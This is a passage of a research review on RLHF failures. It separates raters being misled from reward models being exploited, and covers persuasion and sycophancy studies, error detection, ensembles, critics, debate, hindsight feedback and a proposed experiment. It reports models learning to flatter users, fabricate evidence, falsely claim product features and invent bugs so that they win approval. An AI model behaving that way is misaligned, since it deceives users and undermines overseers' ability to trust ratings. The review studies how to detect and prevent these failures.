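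Much of this gain seems to come from the smallest models failing at the task. The team scored each message on task completion, meaning whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that scored 2 or less out of 3 had no estimated effect on opinion. After the team adjusted for this score, the effect of size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. A 7-billion-parameter model persuaded people about as well as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two leading commercial models at the time. The team had not planned the task-completion analysis in advance, and task completion rises with size, so a small separate effect of size could remain.

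Model size had a clearer effect in conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had about 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Among open models with identical post-training (the training after the initial training on text), a tenfold increase in training compute increased persuasion by 1.8 points.

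With post-training held constant, the larger models in that group were more persuasive and also made accurate claims more often. Rater exploitation requires approval to rise without quality, so the persuasion result alone is not evidence that larger models exploit people more.

### Why training can matter more than size

The pattern was different among models post-trained by their developers, where a tenfold increase in compute added an estimated 0.3 points to persuasiveness (uncertainty range −1.2 to +1.9). The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. That difference is larger than the 3.2 points the fitted trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, both probably much larger models, but its share of accurate claims was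 12.5 points lower than the older version's.

Comparisons between commercial models confound size with training, because a company's larger model may also be newer and have different data, raters and reward models. Companies often disclose neither size nor training details. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. The ranking can't show how much of the difference is due to size.

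The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues also tested the effect of training more directly. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's belief. At each turn, open Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters generated at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one with the largest predicted effect. Choosing replies this way raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. With the reward model, the 8-billion-parameter model persuaded people at least as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

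Choosing the best of 12 replies is light optimisation, with a KL divergence of about 1.6 per turn. It still made the model more persuasive to real people, so the reward model had learned something true about how they react. This resembles rater exploitation through a reward model, except that the researchers had made persuasion the explicit goal. Imitation training on the most persuasive conversations had nearly the opposite effect, raising accuracy by 4.9 points without significantly increasing persuasion.

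The falsehoods seem to have been mostly a by-product. When the researchers told the 405-billion-parameter model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. The number of checkable claims, true or false, did predict persuasion. Across prompting strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at that rate would explain about 0.35 points of its 2.3-point gain. It probably increased persuasion in other ways too.

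Even small models can learn to persuade if they are rewarded for it. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, and it became about as persuasive as much larger models. However, its audience was other language models. The study's 45 human participants only judged whether such an audience's opinions changed in reasonable ways.

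### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that leading AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare for about eight hours. The gap was still 4.1 points after the debaters had practised against the AI and studied its replies. It disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

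The people in these conversations were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly the listener felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A rater who rewards an answer for being informative could easily make the same mistake. A larger model may have more facts to offer, but the advantage was attributed to the volume of information, and the experiment did not vary model size while holding training fixed.

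Persuasion in everyday use can be much weaker. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy. After eight weeks, their support for the policy had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants by 21 points. The covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, and users could avoid a long political argument. Raters are less protected in this way because their job is to read and judge the answer.

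### Why political opinion is a weak proxy

Many political questions have no agreed correct answer, so researchers can't compare a change of opinion with R*. Someone who changes their mind after hearing good evidence may be better informed. Most political studies also measure how far opinions move along a scale, whereas a rater usually accepts an answer or picks the better of two. An answer can win a comparison because it is clear and well organised, even if it changes nobody's beliefs.

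Studies of political persuasion could understate or overstate how easily raters are misled. People often have long-held political views, while a rater may have no opinion about whether a program handles large inputs and may accept the first plausible explanation. That would make raters easier to mislead than voters. But raters can also run the program or look up a claim, and their employer may pay them to be accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on a rater doesn't have to last, because the label enters the training data whether or not the rater later has doubts.

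Persuasion studies also usually tell the model to persuade. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines persuasion as an intentional attempt to change someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour, which excludes a policy that misleads people only because misleading answers happened to earn reward. The instruction may make little difference, however. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points. This was not detectably less than the effect of a chatbot told to persuade.

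Two studies come closer to measuring whether people approve of wrong answers. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. People rated the chatbot as more informative when it promoted the conspiracy, and reported more trust in AI afterwards. The researchers had allowed the models to lie. When they told the models to use only accurate information, the models became much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

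In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants factual and reasoning questions with two possible answers. Participants answered alone, discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, and then answered those five again. When they never learned the correct answers, an assistant that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that always argued for the right answer persuaded them 38% of the time. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, the wrong assistant persuaded them 21% of the time and the right one 67%. Ordinary raters rarely learn whether an answer they approved was correct, so their situation is closer to the version without feedback. However, the researchers chose hard questions on purpose and told the assistant which answer to defend.

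None of these studies shows whether a larger model would get more wrong answers past a rater under the same training.

### Sycophancy in larger models

Early studies found more sycophancy in larger models. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) gave models a short biography of an invented user, then asked questions on which that user probably had strong opinions. On questions about philosophy and AI research, the largest models, with 52 billion parameters, gave the answer that matched the user's views more than 90% of the time. They did this about as often before reinforcement learning from human feedback as after it, so raters could not have been the only cause.

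*Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2023) found a similar trend in Google's PaLM models. Sycophancy rose by about 20% from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters, and by a further 10% at 540 billion. Training the smallest model to follow instructions raised its sycophancy by 26%. Sycophancy fell when the researchers trained models on simple artificial examples in which the user's opinion had no bearing on whether a claim was true.

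The early trend plausibly arose because larger models are better at inferring what a user believes. A model can't tailor its answer to someone's politics if it can't infer them from a biography. But larger models have also learned more facts. According to the theory of Shapira and colleagues, training has little agreement to amplify when a model is confident enough that a user's mistake rarely changes its answer. Size could therefore increase sycophancy on matters of opinion while reducing it on factual questions.

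Newer models don't show a simple trend with size. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a user profile raised inappropriate agreement much more in the small GPT-4o Mini than in Claude 4.6 Opus, but the two models come from different companies and were trained differently. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is better evidence that training matters, because it made an existing model more sycophantic. Yang and colleagues also found that preference training could raise or lower sycophancy in small open models.

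### Mistakes that are harder to spot

The most relevant evidence comes from studies of checking. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether a model's explanation helps a reader tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Most of their readers were AI judges. The judges first saw only the answer, then the answer with its explanation. The score is an average over four groups of answers, formed by whether the answer was correct and whether the judge had got it right without the explanation:

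score = ¼ (wrong, first accepted + wrong, first rejected + correct, first rejected + correct, first accepted).

Each term is the judges' accuracy on that group after they read the explanation. A judge who accepts everything scores 50%, even if the model is usually right.

Zhu and colleagues followed an 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3.1, through several stages of training. On school arithmetic problems, they looked at wrong answers that judges had accepted when shown no explanation. The model's explanations led judges to reject 72% of these answers after imitation training, but only 60% after preference training. Because the model's size did not change, this drop is an effect of training. The researchers suggest that preference training made the explanations of wrong answers more fluent and removed cues that judges could use.

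They also compared seven models, three with 7 to 8 billion parameters and four more capable ones. On all five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to score worse, mainly because judges missed more of their errors. But the models were trained differently. The questions a strong model gets wrong are also likely to be harder, so judges might miss more of its mistakes even if its explanations were no more convincing. Grouping answers by the judges' first verdict only partly corrects for this, because questions within a group can still differ greatly in difficulty.

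People took part only in a smaller check of the method. Nineteen students judged answers to competition mathematics problems and were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. Their agreement with the AI judges was moderate. The comparison between models relies on the AI judges, so it doesn't establish how human error changes with model size.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) reports a similar trend from a test in which 15 models solved problems and 15 checked the solutions. The checkers identified fewer errors when the solutions came from stronger models. One reason is that when a strong model overlooks a case early in its reasoning, it may carry the mistake through consistently, so no later step looks out of place. Weaker models make more surface errors that a checker can point to.

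Missing steps in reasoning are especially hard to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), AI checkers caught 70–94% of contradictions in flawed reasoning but only 30–68% of omissions, and people also found omissions the hardest to notice. If larger models make fewer contradictions, omissions may make up a larger share of their remaining errors. Raters' habits could also make errors harder to catch. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that human evaluators relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, which a fluent model can supply even when its answer is wrong.

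### Do better reward models leave more of the error with raters?

The experiments with gold models and human labels found that reward models become more accurate with size and data, but more computing power does not make people better judges. It seems to follow that reward-model error will shrink while rater error remains and makes up a growing share of the total error.

In the invented example at the start, reward-model error was 18 points and rater error was 12, so rater error made up 40% of the total. If a better reward model halves its own error to 9 points, rater error makes up 57% of the total, even though it is still 12 points. The argument therefore predicts that rater error will be a larger share of the total, but not necessarily a larger amount. As the first table in this section shows, the amount could fall if larger policies give far fewer wrong answers.

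The argument assumes that the developer trains the reward model to predict human approval. If a program checks the answers, or experts with plenty of time supply the labels, a better reward model may bring R-train closer to R* and avoid some of the mistakes ordinary raters make. If an AI judge applies a written standard, the remaining error may come from the standard, as it did in the checklist experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues.

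It also assumes that reward models improve faster than policies learn to exploit them. Gao and colleagues found that policy size had little effect, but Raychev and colleagues found that the largest policy peaked and declined sooner under one fixed judge. If the same happens elsewhere, enlarging the policy but keeping the old reward model could increase reward-model error.

People don't improve without help, but the participants studied by Jones and colleagues became much better at resisting a bad adviser once they saw the correct answers. Telling people about the adviser can also help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that showing people a chatbot's persuasive instructions before the conversation reduced the chatbot's estimated effect on all 60 political issues tested. A general warning may be too weak, since *Just the Facts* found no detectable reduction when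 people learned only that the AI would try to persuade them. Neither warning would expose an honest-looking mistake by a policy that wasn't instructed to mislead, but AI-written critiques and debates might help raters find it.

Raters without such help may judge answers less accurately as the answers improve, because the remaining mistakes are harder to see. A better reward model could increase the raters' error if it allows the developer to optimise for longer, because this would also strengthen any habit that raters overrate, such as a confident tone.

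## Interventions that correct only the reward model or only the human judging

A developer can learn where a failure comes from by repairing only one stage of training. If a better reward model, fitted to the same labels, makes the policy less sycophantic, errors in the old reward model contributed to the sycophancy. If better-informed raters supply new labels and the developer refits the same kind of reward model, any improvement suggests that the original raters' mistakes contributed. If a repair changes nothing, the other stage is more likely to be the source, though the repair may have been too weak.

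Correcting only the reward model and correcting only the human judging can remove overlapping parts of the same error. In the earlier example, raters gave 10 extra points for a confident tone and the reward model gave 25. A perfect reward model would still give the raters' 10. If the raters ignored tone instead, their labels wouldn't favour confidence, so a reward model refitted to those labels would have no preference to exaggerate, and all 25 points could disappear. That result would show that the raters contributed to the error, but it wouldn't rule out a contribution from the reward model.

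An intervention can also reduce exploitation simply by keeping the policy closer to the starting model. Any change that does this, including stopping training early, limits both kinds of exploitation, so a fair test compares policies that have moved equally far from the starting model.

### Several reward models instead of one

The best-known repair to the reward model is an ensemble. The developer trains several reward models and combines their scores, hoping that they make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested this in the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. The researchers trained five proxies on identical labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Only the random seed differed, which changed the initial weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training data. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, by taking the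 lowest, or by penalising disagreement:

combined score = mean − λ · variance.

Suppose that four proxies give answer A a score of 2 and a faulty fifth gives it 7, while all five give answer B 2.5. The one faulty score is enough to make the mean favour A, by 3 to 2.5. The lowest score favours B, by 2.5 to 2. The disagreement penalty with λ = 0.5 also favours B, because it cuts A's score to 1 and leaves B's at 2.5.

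With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for a single proxy. When the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, the advantage grew to as much as 75%. The two cautious methods showed no overoptimisation, but taking the mean still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious methods prevented overoptimisation only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which substantially lowered the final gold score.

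These results show that ensembles can correct reward-model error, but not how much of a real system's failure comes from that error, because the gold-model design leaves out rater error.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons instead. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into a reward model five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but they disagreed about the answers that optimisation selects. When two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time.

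Ensembles of reward models helped more when their members came from separate pretraining runs. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n sampling with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run won 87.3% of the time, and one whose members came from separate runs won 90%. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared some of the members' errors. A language model that had not seen those comparisons detected more overoptimisation after reinforcement learning, but no people judged the results.

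Even the most diverse ensembles did not prevent some failures. When a policy was trained to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%. In the human comparisons, lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers. The raters apparently did not favor lists, so this looks like an error shared by every reward model in the ensemble. With another ensemble, summaries doubled in length, although raters only slightly preferred longer ones.

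A simple decomposition explains why an ensemble misses such errors. For member i,

score = quality + rater bias + shared model error + individual errorᵢ.

Ensemble members differ only in the last term. The first three are the same for every member, so they add nothing to the variance and are fully included in the mean and the lowest score. If raters' labels favour a confident tone by one point, every well-fitted member adds one point for confidence, and the disagreement penalty for that point is zero. Adding members trained on the same labels gives a more precise estimate of the raters' judgement, including its flaws. Training members on labels from different groups of raters could expose a bias that only some groups have, but not a misconception that all the groups share.

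If an ensemble removes a failure, the cause was therefore probably reward-model exploitation, but a failure that remains could have come from either stage, as the lists show.

### Discounting fragile scores

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fix that needs only one reward model. In its training method, the policy generates several answers to each prompt, and an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a reward-model error gives an advantage the wrong sign, training reinforces a bad answer or suppresses a good one.

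For each answer, the method calculates how much the weights of the reward model's final layer would have to change to flip the sign:

radius = |advantage| / (distance between the answer's features and the group's average features).

The features are the numbers that the final layer converts into a score. An answer that scores barely above average but has unusual features has a small radius, so the sign of its advantage is unreliable. The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/radius, where a larger ε means more caution. If ε = 0.2, an answer with a radius of 2 keeps 90% of its influence and one with a radius of 0.25 keeps 20%. An answer with a radius of 0.1 gets a weight of −1, which reverses its effect on training.

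The table shows how often a gold model preferred the policy's answers to reference answers.

| | Summaries, 1-billion-parameter policy | Summaries, 1.5-billion-parameter policy | General instructions, 3-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 47.9% |
| Standard training | 21.0% | 66.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble of three smaller reward models | 6.1% | 59.6% | 46.9% |
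| Discounting fragile scores | 60.0% | 66.0% | 50.8% |

The method helped greatly in the first setting but not at all in the second. The ensemble did worse than standard training on both summary tasks, so its success in the earlier study doesn't hold in every setup. Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by its gold-model win rate, a measurement developers seldom have. The gold score collapsed under a very weak KL penalty, with or without the new method.

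The gold model also supplied the training labels, so the experiment involved no human raters. The method would probably miss a bias that raters share, because a consistent preference in the labels tends to produce a clear difference in score, which usually means a large radius.

### Critiques that help raters find mistakes

Interventions that correct the human judging usually give raters a second opinion. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked labellers to write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. Other labellers then listed every fault they could find, with no time limit. They found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with eight model-written critiques to consult. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms made with help valid, compared with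 73% of those made without it, so the labellers weren't simply accepting whatever the model suggested.

Critiques also lowered labellers' average rating of ordinary model-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. If most of the extra criticisms were valid, the unaided labellers had made an error by rating the summaries too highly. Even with critiques, labellers missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

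In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to real ChatGPT training data. They trained CriticGPT, a model related to GPT-4, to criticise computer code. It found substantially more of the deliberately inserted bugs than human contractors did, although the contractors typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

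The team then ran the critic on training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When the critic flagged a problem, contractors reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases the critique led them to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison overstates the critic's effect, because the 24% covers only answers the critic flagged. If it flagged half of all "flawless" answers, the reviews would have exposed serious problems in about 12% of the total.

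Still, some of the labels were mistakes that contractors recognised once the critic pointed them out. A reward model that fitted those labels more closely would have reproduced the mistakes. The experiment did not measure how much they affected ChatGPT, because the team did not train a policy on the corrected labels. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal evaluation would compare policies trained with and without critiques, but that this was too expensive.

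### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and the rater decides between them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used reading questions from QuALITY, which Wen and colleagues also used. The debaters could read the passages but the judges could not, and a program marked which of the debaters' quotations really appeared in the text.

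Human judges who saw only the question and two possible answers were right 60% of the time. Judges who also had a single AI adviser, which the researchers told to defend the wrong answer half the time, were right 78% of the time. Judges who had a debate instead were right 88% of the time.

The researchers also selected the most persuasive of several arguments to show AI judges. Selecting for persuasiveness made the judges less accurate when they heard from a single adviser, because it helped wrong advisers more than right ones, but more accurate in debates, where it gave more help to the debater with the right answer. A policy in ordinary RLHF is like the single adviser, since nobody argues against it. Whether pressure to persuade leads to rater exploitation may therefore depend partly on whether raters hear opposing arguments.

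Khan and colleagues warn that their results depend on verified quotations. Without them, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right, much as the trained policy in Wen and colleagues' experiment fabricated evidence. The judges also lacked information rather than skill, so debate might help less when a rater can read everything but can't follow the reasoning.

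Later trials have had mixed results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it correctly 70.1% of the time with debate. AI judges imitating such people reached 78.5%. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), debate made no difference to raters' fact-checking, whether the AI assistant was right or wrong, and the researchers suspect that the raters ignored the debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the difference described in its title, which matters for developers who have replaced their raters with AI judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines debate as a source of reward labels. It also cites research in which every oversight method tested, including debate, succeeded less often as the supervised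 system grew stronger.

### When the aid is wrong

A persuasive critic could mislead raters just as a persuasive policy can. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who receive an answer with a convincing explanation may always defer to the assistant, which would defeat the purpose of having raters.

Some of the evidence supports this worry. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered questions after seeing an AI system's two best answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly but did not improve significantly on the others, where they adopted the AI's wrong answers more often than not. Other participants answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers, and they seemed less likely to defer to it. But they scored 25.1 points lower than those who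 saw its two best answers on questions the AI had answered correctly.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that reviewers caught most of the incorrect recommendations but followed some, and that the advice did more good than harm overall.

However, raters' average accuracy is the wrong measure of an aid when their labels train a reward model. Suppose that unaided raters choose the better answer 70% of the time on every pair. Their mistakes are random, so with enough labels a reward model can rank every pair correctly. Suppose that the raters then get help from a critic that is right about 85% of pairs, and that they choose the better answer 90% of the time when the critic is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. Their average accuracy rises to 82.5%, but on 15% of pairs most raters now prefer the worse answer. If the critic's mistakes follow a pattern,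 such as overlooking one type of bug, the reward model can learn the pattern and the policy can exploit it.

McAleese and colleagues also warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with it did so less often than CriticGPT alone, but more often than contractors working without it. The team trained CriticGPT on contractors' ratings of its critiques, so it could have learned to write critiques that merely sounded right. The inserted bugs guarded against this because contractors knew what a good critique should find.

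A critic may also fail to mention flaws that it can detect. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, though the models' ability to criticise them improved faster than the difficulty increased. But they found no clear sign that the models' critiques were catching up with their ability to tell good answers from bad.

### Feedback after the outcome is known

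*RLHS* gives raters more information by delaying their feedback. In its main experiment, a chatbot advises a shopper on three products whose features only the chatbot can see. In ordinary RLHF, the rater judges the conversation before knowing how the purchase turned out, whereas in RLHS the rater first learns whether the product met the shopper's needs.

During training, Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, simulated the raters by playing the shopper, predicting the outcomes and giving the feedback. Training on immediate feedback steadily raised satisfaction but made the purchases worse, and the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training on feedback given after the outcome raised both satisfaction and the quality of purchases.

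The researchers then tested two of the finished chatbots on 200 people. A purchase scored −1 if it lacked a required feature, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
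| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought, so a developer who measured only immediate approval would have seen no reason to prefer the better one.

This study provides stronger evidence about the judging stage than the critique and debate experiments do, because the researchers trained policies on the improved feedback and tested them on people. The two chatbots learned directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model, and differed mainly in what their rater knew. However, a language model made the training judgements, so the study doesn't measure how often human raters would have rewarded the false claims. Even so, the human participants were at first just as satisfied with the misleading chatbot as with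 the other one.

The simulated outcome must not depend on what the chatbot said, because otherwise the chatbot could earn reward by making the forecast more optimistic. The method is easiest to apply when the outcome is a plain fact, such as whether a television has the required resolution. The researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture the long-term effects of advice.

### Subtracting agreement from the reward

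A developer can also penalise sycophancy directly. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activity. They then subtracted the probe's score S from the reward R:

corrected reward = R − λS.

They chose λ so that the penalty typically varied three quarters as much as the original reward. To test the corrected reward, they asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems, sometimes adding that the user really liked or disliked the poem. They measured sycophancy by how closely the feedback followed the user's opinion. Best-of-n sampling with up to 32 answers increased sycophancy under the original reward and reduced it under the corrected one.

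Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty of this kind that prevents training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. Both methods can work without anyone knowing why the reward favoured agreement. Suppose the reward model scores flattering feedback 0.4 points above frank feedback. A penalty of 0.5 on flattery puts frank feedback ahead by 0.1, whether the raters preferred flattery or the reward model inferred their preferences incorrectly. The penalty overrides both with the developer's judgement, so its success does not show whether the raters or the reward model caused the problem. It may also discourage agreement with users who are right, unless the probe can distinguish this from agreement with users who are wrong.

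Fresh raters' reactions would be more informative. If they prefer the less flattering policy, the original reward model had probably learned raters' preferences incorrectly. If they like it less, the reward model had probably learned those preferences correctly, and the penalty is moving the policy away from them.

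## Experiments that could tell the two failures apart

Having new raters judge a finished policy shows whether people like its answers, but not whether those answers are correct or when in training the reward stopped tracking quality. A fuller study would follow several measures through training, on questions with known answers. Nobody appears to have run such a study, though researchers have tried several of its parts separately. The combined design, the signatures and the predictions about model size that follow are inferences from the error split.

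### The basic design

The study needs questions whose answers someone can check, such as programming problems with full sets of tests. Raters working under ordinary time limits accept or reject the starting policy's answers. The researchers train a reward model on these verdicts and optimise the policy against it, saving checkpoints along the way. Equal steps in the square root of the KL divergence, for example checkpoints at 2, 8 and 18, would spread them sensibly. At each checkpoint, the policy answers the same new questions, and the researchers record four percentages:

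- predicted approval, the share of answers the reward model expects raters to accept
- hurried approval, the share that new raters from the same pool accept under the same time limit
- aided approval, the share that raters accept with no time limit, checking tools and AI-written critiques
- correctness, the share that match the answer key or pass every test.

Raters shouldn't know which checkpoint an answer came from or judge the same question twice.

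Measuring performance only before and after training can miss the point where it starts to decline. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy with a weak medical judge, its score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training score kept rising almost to the end, so it didn't reveal the decline.

Earlier studies cover parts of this design. Stiennon and colleagues compared predicted with actual approval at several KL divergences, but had no answer key. Wen and colleagues measured both hurried raters' approval and correctness, but only before and after training. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tracked how accurately people with limited time checked solutions as training went on. People's accuracy rose for a policy trained to write correct solutions that a small checking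 model would accept, and fell for one trained to fool that model. Hurried people's errors can therefore change measurably during training, though the policy that misled them was designed to mislead.

### Putting the four measures on one scale

Raters should answer one yes-or-no question, "Is this answer correct?", because an answer key can't be used to judge tone. Hurried approval, aided approval and correctness can then each be measured as a percentage of the same set of answers.

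To convert the reward model's raw scores into predicted approval rates, the researchers collect answers from the starting policy that the reward model wasn't trained on. Before training the policy, they group these answers by score and measure what share of each group raters accept. If raters accept 70% of answers scoring between 1.2 and 1.5, each later answer in that range has a predicted approval of 0.70. A checkpoint's predicted approval is the average over its answers.

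Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, tested conversions of this kind on human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. Grouping by score worked about as well as fitting a smooth curve. They also derived a formula for the gain in human ratings after light optimisation:

gain ≈ A√K + BK, with A = √2 · Cov(J, r) / σᵣ.

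K is the KL divergence, J the human rating, r the proxy score and σᵣ its standard deviation. B measures how the gain bends as optimisation continues. The formula has the same form as the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to their gold scores.

Suppose raters accept half of the starting answers, so that verdicts scored 0 or 1 have a standard deviation of 0.5, and suppose the verdicts have a correlation of 0.4 with reward scores. Then A is 0.28, and if B is small, approval should rise by about 9 points at K = 0.1. In a test with a policy that Choi and colleagues actually trained, the gain was only about half the ideal figure, so a checkpoint at K = 0.1 would probably be too early to show much.

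The researchers must freeze the conversion before training. If they refitted it at every checkpoint, predicted approval would match hurried approval by construction, and the results would not show any reward-model error. Choi and colleagues claim accuracy for their forecasts only up to K = 0.1, far less than ordinary training covers. The frozen conversion will probably fail at later checkpoints, and the study aims to measure how badly.

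A frozen conversion hides one kind of error. Random noise makes high-scoring answers worse than their scores suggest, but the conversion already accounts for this because it is based on how often raters accepted such answers. A gap that opens later comes mostly from new kinds of answer or from scores higher than any in the first sample. Adding some best-of-n selections to that sample would extend its range.

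### What each failure would look like

With four measures, the error splits into three parts:

predicted approval − correctness = (predicted − hurried) + (hurried − aided) + (aided − correctness).

The reward model's error is the approval it predicts minus the approval that hurried raters give. Hurried raters' approval minus the approval of raters given more time and help is the rater error that time and help remove. The aided raters' approval minus the answers' actual correctness is the rater error that remains.

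All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Start | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted approval | 50 | 60 | 72 | 84 |
| Hurried approval | 50 | 59 | 70 | 61 |
| Aided approval | 45 | 54 | 57 | 49 |
| Correctness | 42 | 51 | 51 | 46 |
| Predicted − hurried | 0 | 1 | 2 | 23 |
| Hurried − aided | 5 | 5 | 13 | 12 |
| Aided − correctness | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

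Up to checkpoint 1, all four measures rise by 9 or 10 points. This is real improvement, and the raters' small initial error stays the same.

Between checkpoints 1 and 2, predicted approval rises by 12 points and hurried approval by 11, while correctness stays at 51%, so this is rater exploitation. Aided approval rises by only 3 points, so better judging would have prevented 8 of those 11 points. If hurried raters accept 46 of the 51 correct answers at both checkpoints, their false positive rate rises from 27% (13 of the 49 wrong answers) to 49% (24 of 49).

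Between checkpoints 2 and 3, predicted approval rises by another 12 points but hurried approval falls by 9, which indicates reward-model exploitation. Correctness also falls. A developer who tracked only hurried approval would keep checkpoint 2, where it is highest, even though raters overrate the policy most at that checkpoint.

Correctness can also rise without approval if raters fail to recognise an improvement, as in Wen and colleagues' control on the reading task.

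The reward model may share the raters' weakness because it learned a bias from their labels, or because it made an error of its own that happens to fool people too. The pattern at checkpoint 2 is consistent with both explanations, so telling them apart requires changing the labels.

### Relabelling the optimised answers

One such change is to have the same pool of raters judge the answers from checkpoint 3, then retrain the reward model with those verdicts included. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that labels on the new answers matter because even unlimited data from the starting policy may not lead to the best policy.

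In the invented example, the retrained reward model should predict about 61% approval for the checkpoint 3 answers instead of 84%. It should not predict 46%, because the raters' verdicts contain no evidence of the remaining 15-point gap. If the researchers then train a new policy against the retrained model, reward-model error should shrink but rater error should persist.

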